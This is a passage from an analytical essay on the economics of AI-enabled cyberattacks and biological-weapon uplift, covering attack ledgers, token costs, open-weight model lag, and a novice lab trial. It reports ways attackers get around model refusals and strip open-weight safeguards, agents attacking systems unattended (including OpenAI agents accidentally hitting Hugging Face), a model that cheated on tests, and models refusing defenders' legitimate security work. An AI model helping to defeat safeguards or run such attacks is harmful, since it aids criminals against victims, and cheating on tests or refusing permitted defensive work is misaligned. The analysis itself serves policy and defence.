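The ledger counts published reports, and some attacks are more likely to be discovered and published than others. An AI company can read the prompts sent to its own models but cannot see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on a private machine. Investigators also find careless operators more easily than careful ones. Both Cairn and exploit_agent were discovered because their users left a server open.

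Publishers also tend to report the cases they find interesting. In 2024, a criminal who asked a chatbot to improve a fraudulent email could make the news. By late 2026 this was so ordinary that many investigators would not mention it, while an attack run by agents would still get its own report. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise new threats.

These effects can greatly distort the proportions. Suppose agents ran 100 of 400 attacks and people with AI assistance ran the other 300. If investigators published 60% of the agent-run attacks and 20% of the others, a ledger would contain 60 of each. Half the reports would describe agent-run attacks, though agents ran only a quarter of all attacks.

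Even so, the rise from 16% to 45% probably reflects a real change. More investigation alone would raise the number of reports of both kinds but have little effect on the share. A change in what people find newsworthy could raise the share, but the agents also got much better over the same period, as AISI's tests show, and detailed logs support several of the 2026 cases.

The reports vary in quality. Miessler grades 146 as confirmed, which requires direct evidence such as recovered prompts, and 110 as strong, which usually means that a security company inferred the use of AI from the attacker's code. The other 33 are only suspected. Only 57 of all the entries have two or more independent publishers. Entries are not weighted by the size of the attack, so the Cairn campaign against 1,200 sites counts the same as one failed phone call with a cloned voice.

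The ledger therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate or total damage. It usually omits attacks that failed quietly or succeeded without the victim noticing.

### What attackers ask a model to do

AI companies can look at attempted attacks before anyone reports a victim. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

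Preparation was by far the most common use, with 69% of the accounts using Claude to develop tools or other resources for attacks. Nearly all of these accounts wanted malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Attackers may have preferred to do this part themselves, Claude may have refused to help, or most of the users may never have got into a network.

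Use of the model shifted towards the later stages of attacks during the year. Requests for help with finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% from the first half to the second, while requests related to phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

That last figure doesn't mean that harm rose by the same amount. The risk score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so someone who built working malware but never used it can score highly. Anthropic says that better detection may explain part of the increase. Guru and colleagues also chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because there was enough detail to classify what the users had done, which favours users who did a lot.

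The findings on skill are more informative about operator effort. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20. Before language models, using that many techniques might have suggested an experienced team. But using a technique is easier than using it well, and the comparison doesn't show which users managed to break into any system.

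The Chinese espionage group got the highest possible risk score, although it used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of users rated medium-risk. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to the group's harness, which connected Claude Code to free hacking tools so that the agent could run them itself and choose the next step from the results. In 2025, building such a system set a capable group apart from other users, but a year later a criminal could download one called Cairn.

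### Which costs still stop attackers?

Integration work is now a smaller obstacle than it was, because a criminal can use a free hacking harness and needs only one that works. A second site that Miessler built lists 154 of these harnesses. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) reports that 26 groups have used 14 of them in real attacks, and that seven of the harnesses have links to confirmed breaches. The small proportion could mean that most of the tools are poor, or that attackers, like other software users, settle on a few good ones.

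Someone still has to set up the harness, but the open panels suggest that some operators can do this without knowing how to secure it. Such mistakes don't prevent the attack, but they let investigators watch it and warn the victims.

The price of computing hardly limits attacks on ordinary websites any more, and neither does a failure rate above 90%. Failure mattered more to the espionage group, which had about 30 specific targets and got into only a handful. Nobody has published a record like Cairn's of cheap, unattended agents getting into well-monitored networks.

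Making money from access is the least documented step. The table lists the cases with the most detail about what happened after the break-in.

| Operation | Who was breached | What the attacker is known to have gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extortion with Claude Code, reported August 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Stolen data; no known payments |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | A handful of about 30 targets | Access to government and other networks |
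| Six-hour credential theft, reported September 2026 | One cloud account, then many third parties' logins | Thousands of credentials; use unknown |
| Card theft, reported September 2026 | 25 companies | At least 600,000 card records |
| Cairn campaign, September and October 2026 | More than 100 companies | Access; extent of data theft unknown |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | Some stolen data |
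| Attack on OpenCode, October 2026 | 1.4% of users | Users' money, up to $1,700 each |

The card theft that Gambit documented and Claims Journal mentions shows how little a criminal may need to earn per stolen record to cover the token cost of a breach. The 600,000 records average 24,000 per company. Even at one cent per record, the average company would bring in $240, almost five times the token cost of a breach in the Cairn campaign. The two campaigns may have had very different costs, and most websites don't hold 24,000 card numbers, but a shop that does is easily worth $50 in tokens to someone who knows where to sell them.

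None of these reports describes an agent selling the stolen data. Finding buyers for 600,000 card numbers may be a bottleneck, as finding money mules was for thieves with stolen bank passwords.

AI is starting to help attackers choose which files to steal. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code inside six organisations in June 2026, including an Australian energy utility. Gambit found attackers using AI to pick out valuable business information in that case and two others. Sorting thousands of documents used to take a person many hours, and a gang that finds the most damaging ones can demand a larger ransom.

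Attackers can profit from some kinds of access without finding a buyer. Those who broke into user accounts on OpenCode, an AI programming platform, spent the users' money directly. OpenCode's founder said an autonomous model had been attacking the company's systems continuously for 48 hours. In such a case, the agent could do almost all the work, and the attacker would profit as soon as the agent got in.

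The Cairn hacker's footholds are harder to turn into income, and they don't last. Deere took what it called "necessary remediation actions", and SharkNinja contained the threat, so the hacker has probably lost any access there. But each foothold cost only $50 in tokens, so the hacker can afford to lose most of them. If nine in ten disappear before the hacker earns anything from them, the tenth has to bring in $500 to cover the tokens for all ten, plus the cost of finding someone who will pay.

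## How long do cost and access barriers last?

The cost of a given AI capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and open-weight models have recently matched the hacking skills of closed ones within about four to seven months. A criminal who can't afford an attack today, or can't get access to a suitable model, may therefore only have to wait. How long depends on which costs fall. Human work may stay expensive long after computing becomes cheap, and a thief who uses someone else's account already pays nothing for computing.

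### Why last year's capability gets cheap

The figure of a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year comes from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 to run on the first AI that can do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar trend in the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests.

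One of Epoch AI's examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell about ninefold, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is a rate of about fivefold a year.

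Several kinds of progress lower the cost of inference. New chips do more calculations per dollar. Developers get the same performance from smaller models, often through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Engineers find ways to run the same model with less computing, and newer models often need fewer tokens to reach an answer.

To separate better hardware from better algorithms, *The Price of Progress* divides the price trend for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware prices. For example, if the price of a result fell sixfold in a year while a dollar came to buy 1.5 times as much computing, the remaining fourfold fall would be due to algorithms.

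Competition can lower the price of a capability even when the cost of computing stays the same. The only company offering a capability can charge far more than it spends on computing. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, and customers can choose the cheapest seller.

The price of a token falls more slowly than the price of a result. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier of models (a fall of about 47% a year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (about 36%). Both are much slower than a fivefold annual fall, which is 80%. But someone who wants last year's result can also switch to a cheaper tier or to a model that uses fewer tokens, and these savings multiply.

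The newest capabilities can still stay expensive, because they often require the largest models and long attempts, and few companies can supply them. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high running costs will persist, because models now gain much of their new ability by working for longer, which the user pays for every time. Epoch AI agrees that new tasks can be costly at first. However, Ord analyzed only models that were the best available at release, so he couldn't measure how far the price of the same results fell later. A criminal who is satisfied with last year's best model will pay much less than a spy agency that always wants the current best, which may face a large bill every year.

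Epoch AI expects the fall in prices might slow. Very small models may never be good at long, varied tasks, and heavily distilled ones tend to be brittle. They also do especially well on standard tests, which can make prices seem to fall faster than they do. This matters for hacking, where the cheapest models that AISI priced never finished a whole simulated attack.

Even so, the cost of hacking with AI may be falling faster than Epoch AI's range of estimates. A completed attack on The Last Ones, a test network, cost roughly $1,400 in April 2026. By late 2026, the fastest run on a harder test network cost about $50. Two results on different networks can't establish a rate, but they don't suggest a slowdown.

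### When does a criminal join in?

Suppose a successful attack costs $5,000 in computing, including failed attempts, and brings in $1,000. No criminal would do it for profit. If the computing cost falls tenfold a year, it drops to $1,000 after about 0.7 years (10^0.7 is about 5), so the attack becomes profitable after roughly eight months.

If each success also takes $1,500 of human work to steer the agent, check its results and collect the money, the criminal would lose $500 per success even with free computing. The criminal would therefore never enter unless that work got cheaper.

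In general, let C be the computing cost per success today, V the gain, H the cost of human work per success and d the factor by which computing gets cheaper each year. As long as H is less than V, the attack breaks even after

log(C/(V − H)) / log d years.

| Human work per success | Wait if computing falls tenfold a year | Wait if it falls fivefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 months | 12 months |
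| $500 | 12 months | 17 months |
| $900 | 20 months | 29 months |
| $1,500 | Never | Never |

Falling computing prices will eventually make an attack profitable for the criminal, unless the human work alone costs more than the attack is worth. But better models reduce the human work as well as the token bill. If the $1,500 cost of human work halved every year while the cost of computing fell tenfold, the attack would become profitable after about 14 months. The human steering needed for comparable Chrome exploits fell from 20 hours to 20 minutes, which suggests that the technical parts of an attack may not keep criminals out for long. A permanent barrier is more plausible for parts such as laundering a ransom.

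### The open-weight lag

A criminal also needs access to the capability. Companies with the best hacking models keep the weights private, monitor how customers use the models and can close accounts. Those controls no longer restrict access to a capability once someone releases an open-weight model that has it.

AISI measured this delay in July 2026 by matching open-weight models with closed models that performed about equally well and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

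AISI considers the evidence from its ranges weaker because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also did little to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

At the time, AISI cautioned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There was still a large gap on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. CAISI reported scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2. Later in July, it reported 32% for Kimi K3.

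Partial credit made Kimi K3 look closer to the best closed models than it was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests that Fasano and colleagues ran at Anthropic. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking.

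Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to estimate a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3. Across all kinds of tasks, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

| Open-weight model | Who compared it, and how | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
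| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, exploit tests | Mythos Preview, slightly ahead | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

A similar score doesn't guarantee similar performance in a real attack. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once, though this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In separate tests of finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.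 Such memory wouldn't help a criminal attack a company's private software. But Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code, so memory may distort the scores more than the lag between open-weight and closed models.

An attacker also has to run the model somewhere. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. Paying a hosting company to run the model costs much less than running a private copy, but it is less secret because the company may be able to see the requests.

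### What safeguards cost an attacker

A criminal who can get around a safeguard may still lose time, requests or accounts in doing so. Suppose an account with a closed model costs $100 to set up under a false identity, and the company bans it after 20 attempted attacks on shops. This adds $5 to the cost of each attempt, more than the $4 of computing in the shop example. If 8% of attempts succeed, the bans add $62.50 to the cost of each successful attack.

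Refusals can make a model almost unusable for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. An attacker might therefore not need to defeat its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

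Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. At 64%, an attacker who could keep trying would need fewer than two attempts on average. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is comparing its own product with a competitor's, though the CAISI and SaferAI results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with these findings.

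An attacker with an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards permanently. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. That is more than many lone attackers would spend on one attack, but it is a fixed cost. Over a campaign the size of Cairn's, with 1,200 sites and 100 breaches, it comes to $1 per site or $12 per breach.

Most attackers may not have to pay even that. AISI notes that anyone can redistribute an open-weight model and its developer can't withdraw the copies. Once one person has altered GLM-5.3 and shared the result, other users only need to find the download and trust it. With a closed model, the company can improve its safeguards after each failure, and an attacker risks another ban with every new account.

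### When someone else pays for the tokens

All these prices apply only to attackers who pay their own bills. A criminal who steals the password or access key to an AI account can run up charges that the account's owner has to pay. A criminal can also break into a company's servers and run an open-weight model on them. In the profit formula, c then becomes the cost of obtaining stolen accounts and replacing them when their owners notice, rather than the price of tokens.

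Suppose a stolen account costs $50 and provides $1,000 of tokens before someone shuts it down. Each dollar of tokens then costs the thief five cents, so the $4 attempt on a shop costs 20 cents. The table shows the success rate the thief would need to break even if each success brings in $200.

| Human work per shop | Paying full price for tokens | Using stolen accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 0.1% |
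| 10 minutes, at $60 an hour | 7% | 5.1% |

Stolen computing helps an attacker much more when an agent works unattended than when an operator has to supervise every attack. It also removes much of the incentive to save tokens, so a thief can let an agent pursue hopeless leads for days, as long as the stolen account stays open.

The OpenCode attackers spent up to $1,700 of each affected user's money. At AISI's prices, $1,700 would pay for 20 attempts of 100 million tokens each with Opus 4.6. A person who could not afford a long attack might be able to run one by breaking into a single well-funded account.

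Stolen tokens still have a cost, because a thief who uses an account that would sell for $300 gives up that $300. Spending limits and fraud alerts reduce what each account is worth, and the AI company can still refuse requests or notice an attack. Someone who runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware avoids those checks but has to find powerful chips that nobody is monitoring. The supply of good accounts and servers may therefore limit the thief more than the price of tokens does.

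### How many attackers can a government hold back?

Governments can try to keep dangerous AI capabilities expensive, for instance by restricting chip exports or access to cloud computing. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, sets out a framework for working out how long such controls can last. Counterproliferation here means keeping these capabilities from people and groups a government doesn't trust.

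In this framework, as in the criminal's break-even calculation, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors have a reason to acquire it. The authorities will tolerate only a certain amount of access, so the gap between what they allow and what people want keeps growing. The controls fail when closing that gap takes more enforcement than the authorities can sustain.

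Suppose a capability costs $1 million to acquire, ten groups would pay that much, and the number of groups willing to pay rises tenfold each time the cost falls tenfold. If the cost falls tenfold a year, 100 groups would pay after one year and 1,000 after two. An agency with enough staff to watch 150 groups would reach its limit after about 14 months, even with no change in policy.

Suppose export controls double the cost of acquiring the capability. The agency would then reach its limit less than four months later than it otherwise would, because a cost that falls tenfold a year halves in 0.3 years. Doubling the agency's staff would give the same delay. If the cost fell fivefold a year and the number of groups rose fivefold, either measure would give a delay of about five months.

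Raising the cost of a capability deters only actors who would have paid the old price but not the new one. If the price rises from $1 million to $2 million, a state that values the capability at $10 million will still buy it, and a teenager who would pay $100 would not have bought it at either price. Export controls may therefore do little to stop the most determined attackers, even while they keep out many others.

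Sytsma treats failure as avoidable because it requires several conditions at once, and policy can influence most of them. One recommendation is to invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. An agency that checks each group separately has ten times the work when there are ten times as many groups. If the groups all rent computing from the same few dozen companies, the agency might be able to work through those companies instead. This would help much less against groups that use stolen hardware or run models small enough for a home computer.

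Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences around the inputs needed to turn a capability into a particular kind of harm, because these may remain scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. In financial hacking, these inputs include stolen logins, buyers for stolen data and ways to launder money. In biology, they include materials and laboratory work. Companies have a reason to make AI cheaper because they have millions of ordinary customers, but no comparable legal market makes it easier to launder a ransom. Scarce inputs can therefore keep a criminal out, as the $1,500 did in the earlier example.

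That scarcity may not remain a barrier either, because an attacker who can't get a scarce input has a strong reason to look for a crime that doesn't need it. Ransomware, for example, freed criminals from their dependence on money mules. Governments would have to watch for such substitutes as well as for the scarce inputs.

### Do defenders have to outspend attackers?

Falling prices also make it cheaper for defenders to search their own software for flaws. In the spending race that Breunig described, defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. The argument doesn't depend on Breunig's high estimate of the price. If using ten times as many tokens uncovers more flaws, the side with the larger budget still seems to have an advantage.

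Whether it does depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each run of an AI model has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. The defender makes D runs and fixes every flaw they reveal. The attacker then makes A runs with the same model and finds an average of

10 × 0.99^D × (1 − 0.99^A) flaws.

| Defender's runs | Flaws found by an attacker with 100 runs | Flaws found by an attacker with 5,000 runs |
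| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The amount of searching matters more here than which side searches more. A defender who makes 500 runs leaves almost nothing to find, and so is fairly safe even from an attacker who makes ten times as many. With only 100 runs, the defender is vulnerable even if the attacker makes no more runs than that. New versions of a program bring new flaws, though, so the defender has to keep searching.

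The calculation also assumes that both sides have the same model, and as antirez argued, more runs don't always make up for a weaker model. If the program has an eleventh flaw that only the attacker's model can find, again with a 1% chance per run, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 runs. The defender's weaker model would miss it even in 5,000 runs.

Many defenders don't need to match a rich attacker's budget. If a criminal would gain $200 by attacking a shop, the shop is safe from profit-seeking attacks as long as breaking in costs more than $200 on average, however much money the criminal has. This doesn't help a ministry whose attacker isn't seeking profit.

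Tokens are also only part of the defender's cost. Experienced engineers may have to sort the reports, as they did in AISI's test on its own platform. Someone then has to fix the flaws, and users have to install the fixes. But one fix can protect every user who installs it, so a single search can benefit thousands of organisations.

### The value of a head start

Defenders who get a better model first can find flaws before attackers can. For this reason, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 made similar capabilities available to everyone else about five months after the project began.

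Anthropic has continued this approach with newer models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners, while anyone could use the related Fable 5.1. Axios reported in August that Z.ai also gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in a controlled setting before releasing the weights.

Restricted access leaves out many defenders. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not just a few closed-model companies. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but small teams do maintain a lot of important software.

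Safeguards on public models can also hinder defence. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's requests to check its own software for weaknesses. When OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, closed models didn't help it respond, so it used GLM-5.2. Account verification can solve this for some defenders, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

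A head start also doesn't protect users until they install the repairs. Suppose the developer fixes a flaw on the first day of a five-month head start. If half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install the update each month, about 3% are still exposed when the open-weight model arrives, compared with 59% if a tenth install it each month. An extra five months will probably make no difference to a small online shop that hasn't updated its software in two years. Publishing the repair can also shorten the head start, because attackers can use a model to work out the flaw from the new code.

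## What limits the use of AI for biological weapons?

Tokens would be a tiny part of the cost of a biological attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in which people with almost no laboratory experience used AI models to help them do laboratory work. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens. That many tokens would cost at most $56 with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models now on sale, which is priced at $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, which at $60 an hour comes to $9,360 of labour. Tokens would therefore make up less than 1% of the total cost, even before counting equipment and materials.

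Most of the expense and effort of making a biological weapon lies in materials, equipment, a place to work, months of time and people with the right skills. RAND recommends defending these and other scarce inputs once AI models are easy to get.

Retrying after a failure is also slower and more expensive in a laboratory. A hacking agent that fails can often try again within minutes, for the price of the tokens. If a laboratory step takes a week and works 30% of the time, getting it to succeed takes more than three weeks on average, and every repeat uses more material.

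Repeating failed experiments also makes secrecy harder. Suppose each purchase has a 5% chance of making a supplier suspicious enough to call the police. An attacker who makes ten purchases has about a 60% chance of going unnoticed. If failed experiments double the number of purchases, that chance falls to about 36%.

### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had plenty of money and several trained scientists in the early 1990s. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive ever discovered outside a government. The cult tried repeatedly to make and release biological agents but caused no known casualties. It had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

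The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a study of these efforts in 2011. The researchers interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, concluded that chemical weapons were the more accessible option for terrorists. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but for the biological work, Danzig said, "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (GSN, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's biological work, had trained in virology.

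The feel that Danzig describes is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into writing. A baker uses it to tell by touch when dough is ready, and a biologist uses it to see at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Without this knowledge, a beginner can read every published paper on a technique and still fail at it for months.

Governments with far larger budgets have had the same trouble. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that collecting the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Much depended on less tangible things, such as how managers organised the work. The later book of the same name (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) argues that such programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect,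 however much they spend. Secrecy probably makes this worse, since people who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't easily learn from each other's mistakes.

The American and Soviet programmes both eventually produced weapons, so the need for tacit knowledge can slow a determined government without stopping it. There are also very few cases to learn from. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological agents and spread them through the air: Aum's, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

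Bleek also concludes that repeated failure did not deter the Aum cult. A criminal who kept losing money on online shops would stop, but Aum was not seeking profit. A model that could help such a group correct its mistakes might therefore matter a great deal, even if it helped only a little each time.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI can give this kind of help. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. In this one, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The team randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each group could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

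The participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but they had to learn the laboratory work on their own, without instructions. They had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

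Three core tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

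The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It had a higher success rate at growing cells, and succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025), though leaving out people who dropped out makes that comparison less reliable. The groups did not differ significantly on any other task.

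Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, the team combined all the evidence in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely.

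The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from the internet group's success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%.

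"No significant difference" therefore means that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

In some ways the trial made the job easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some procedures and let participants do the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. But the job was also harder because participants could not ask a person for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the team registered its main measure before the trial began, and the funders had no authority over the design.

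### Why do written tests show more uplift?

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that range is about the same as the high end of the laboratory estimate.

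Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes trials in which people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Partly because of such results, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education acquire such a weapon, and it added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

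Poor manual skill doesn't fully explain the gap. Suppose 20% of novices with a search engine produce a sound plan, compared with 80% of those with AI, and one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. The success rate then rises from 2% to 8%. Poor manual skill keeps both rates low, but success is still four times as likely with AI. Hong and colleagues' results make an effect that large improbable.

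Time may explain more of the gap between the written and laboratory results. A written test measures what someone can work out in hours, while the laboratory participants could go back to the internet every day for eight weeks. If 70% of the internet group and 85% of the AI group eventually arrived at a sound plan, and a tenth of those people succeeded in carrying it out, the success rate would rise only from 7% to 8.5%. A trial of 153 people could not detect a difference that small.

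The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The AI group first requested supplies sooner than the internet group and asked for the right ones about as often. An expert might have noticed the models' mistakes, but the novices usually couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, and finding out in a laboratory can take days.

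Novices did not always know what to ask. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. Experts usually write the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included, whereas a beginner may leave out an important detail. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who used more tokens were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a bigger token budget wouldn't have helped them much.

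The trial also suggests that people can learn some tacit knowledge from videos. More than half of the novices grew cells without a mentor or an AI model, although this was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging them by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Assembling DNA was much harder for the participants, and in this task the models made mistakes in analysing sequences that better models could avoid.

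### Would newer models do better?

The participants used models that are now well out of date, and they had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

Models have since improved at analysing biological sequences. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on predicting how well unfamiliar genetic sequences would work and designing better ones. The model performed about as well as the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On a test of illustrated questions about virology, it scored 58%, while experts averaged 22%. If Hong and colleagues repeated their trial today, the AI group would probably choose the right materials more often.

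Other weaknesses would still hinder a novice. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, presented guesses as firm figures and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten. It also proposed work that didn't fit the available space and staff. The model readily corrected mistakes when users challenged them, but users who didn't know enough to object carried the mistakes forward. Only another laboratory trial can measure how much these errors would hold back a novice.

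### What if the user is already trained?

A trained biologist can catch many of these mistakes and already has some of the hands-on skill, so AI may add more for that person than for a novice. Anthropic tested part of this idea with a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts on plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

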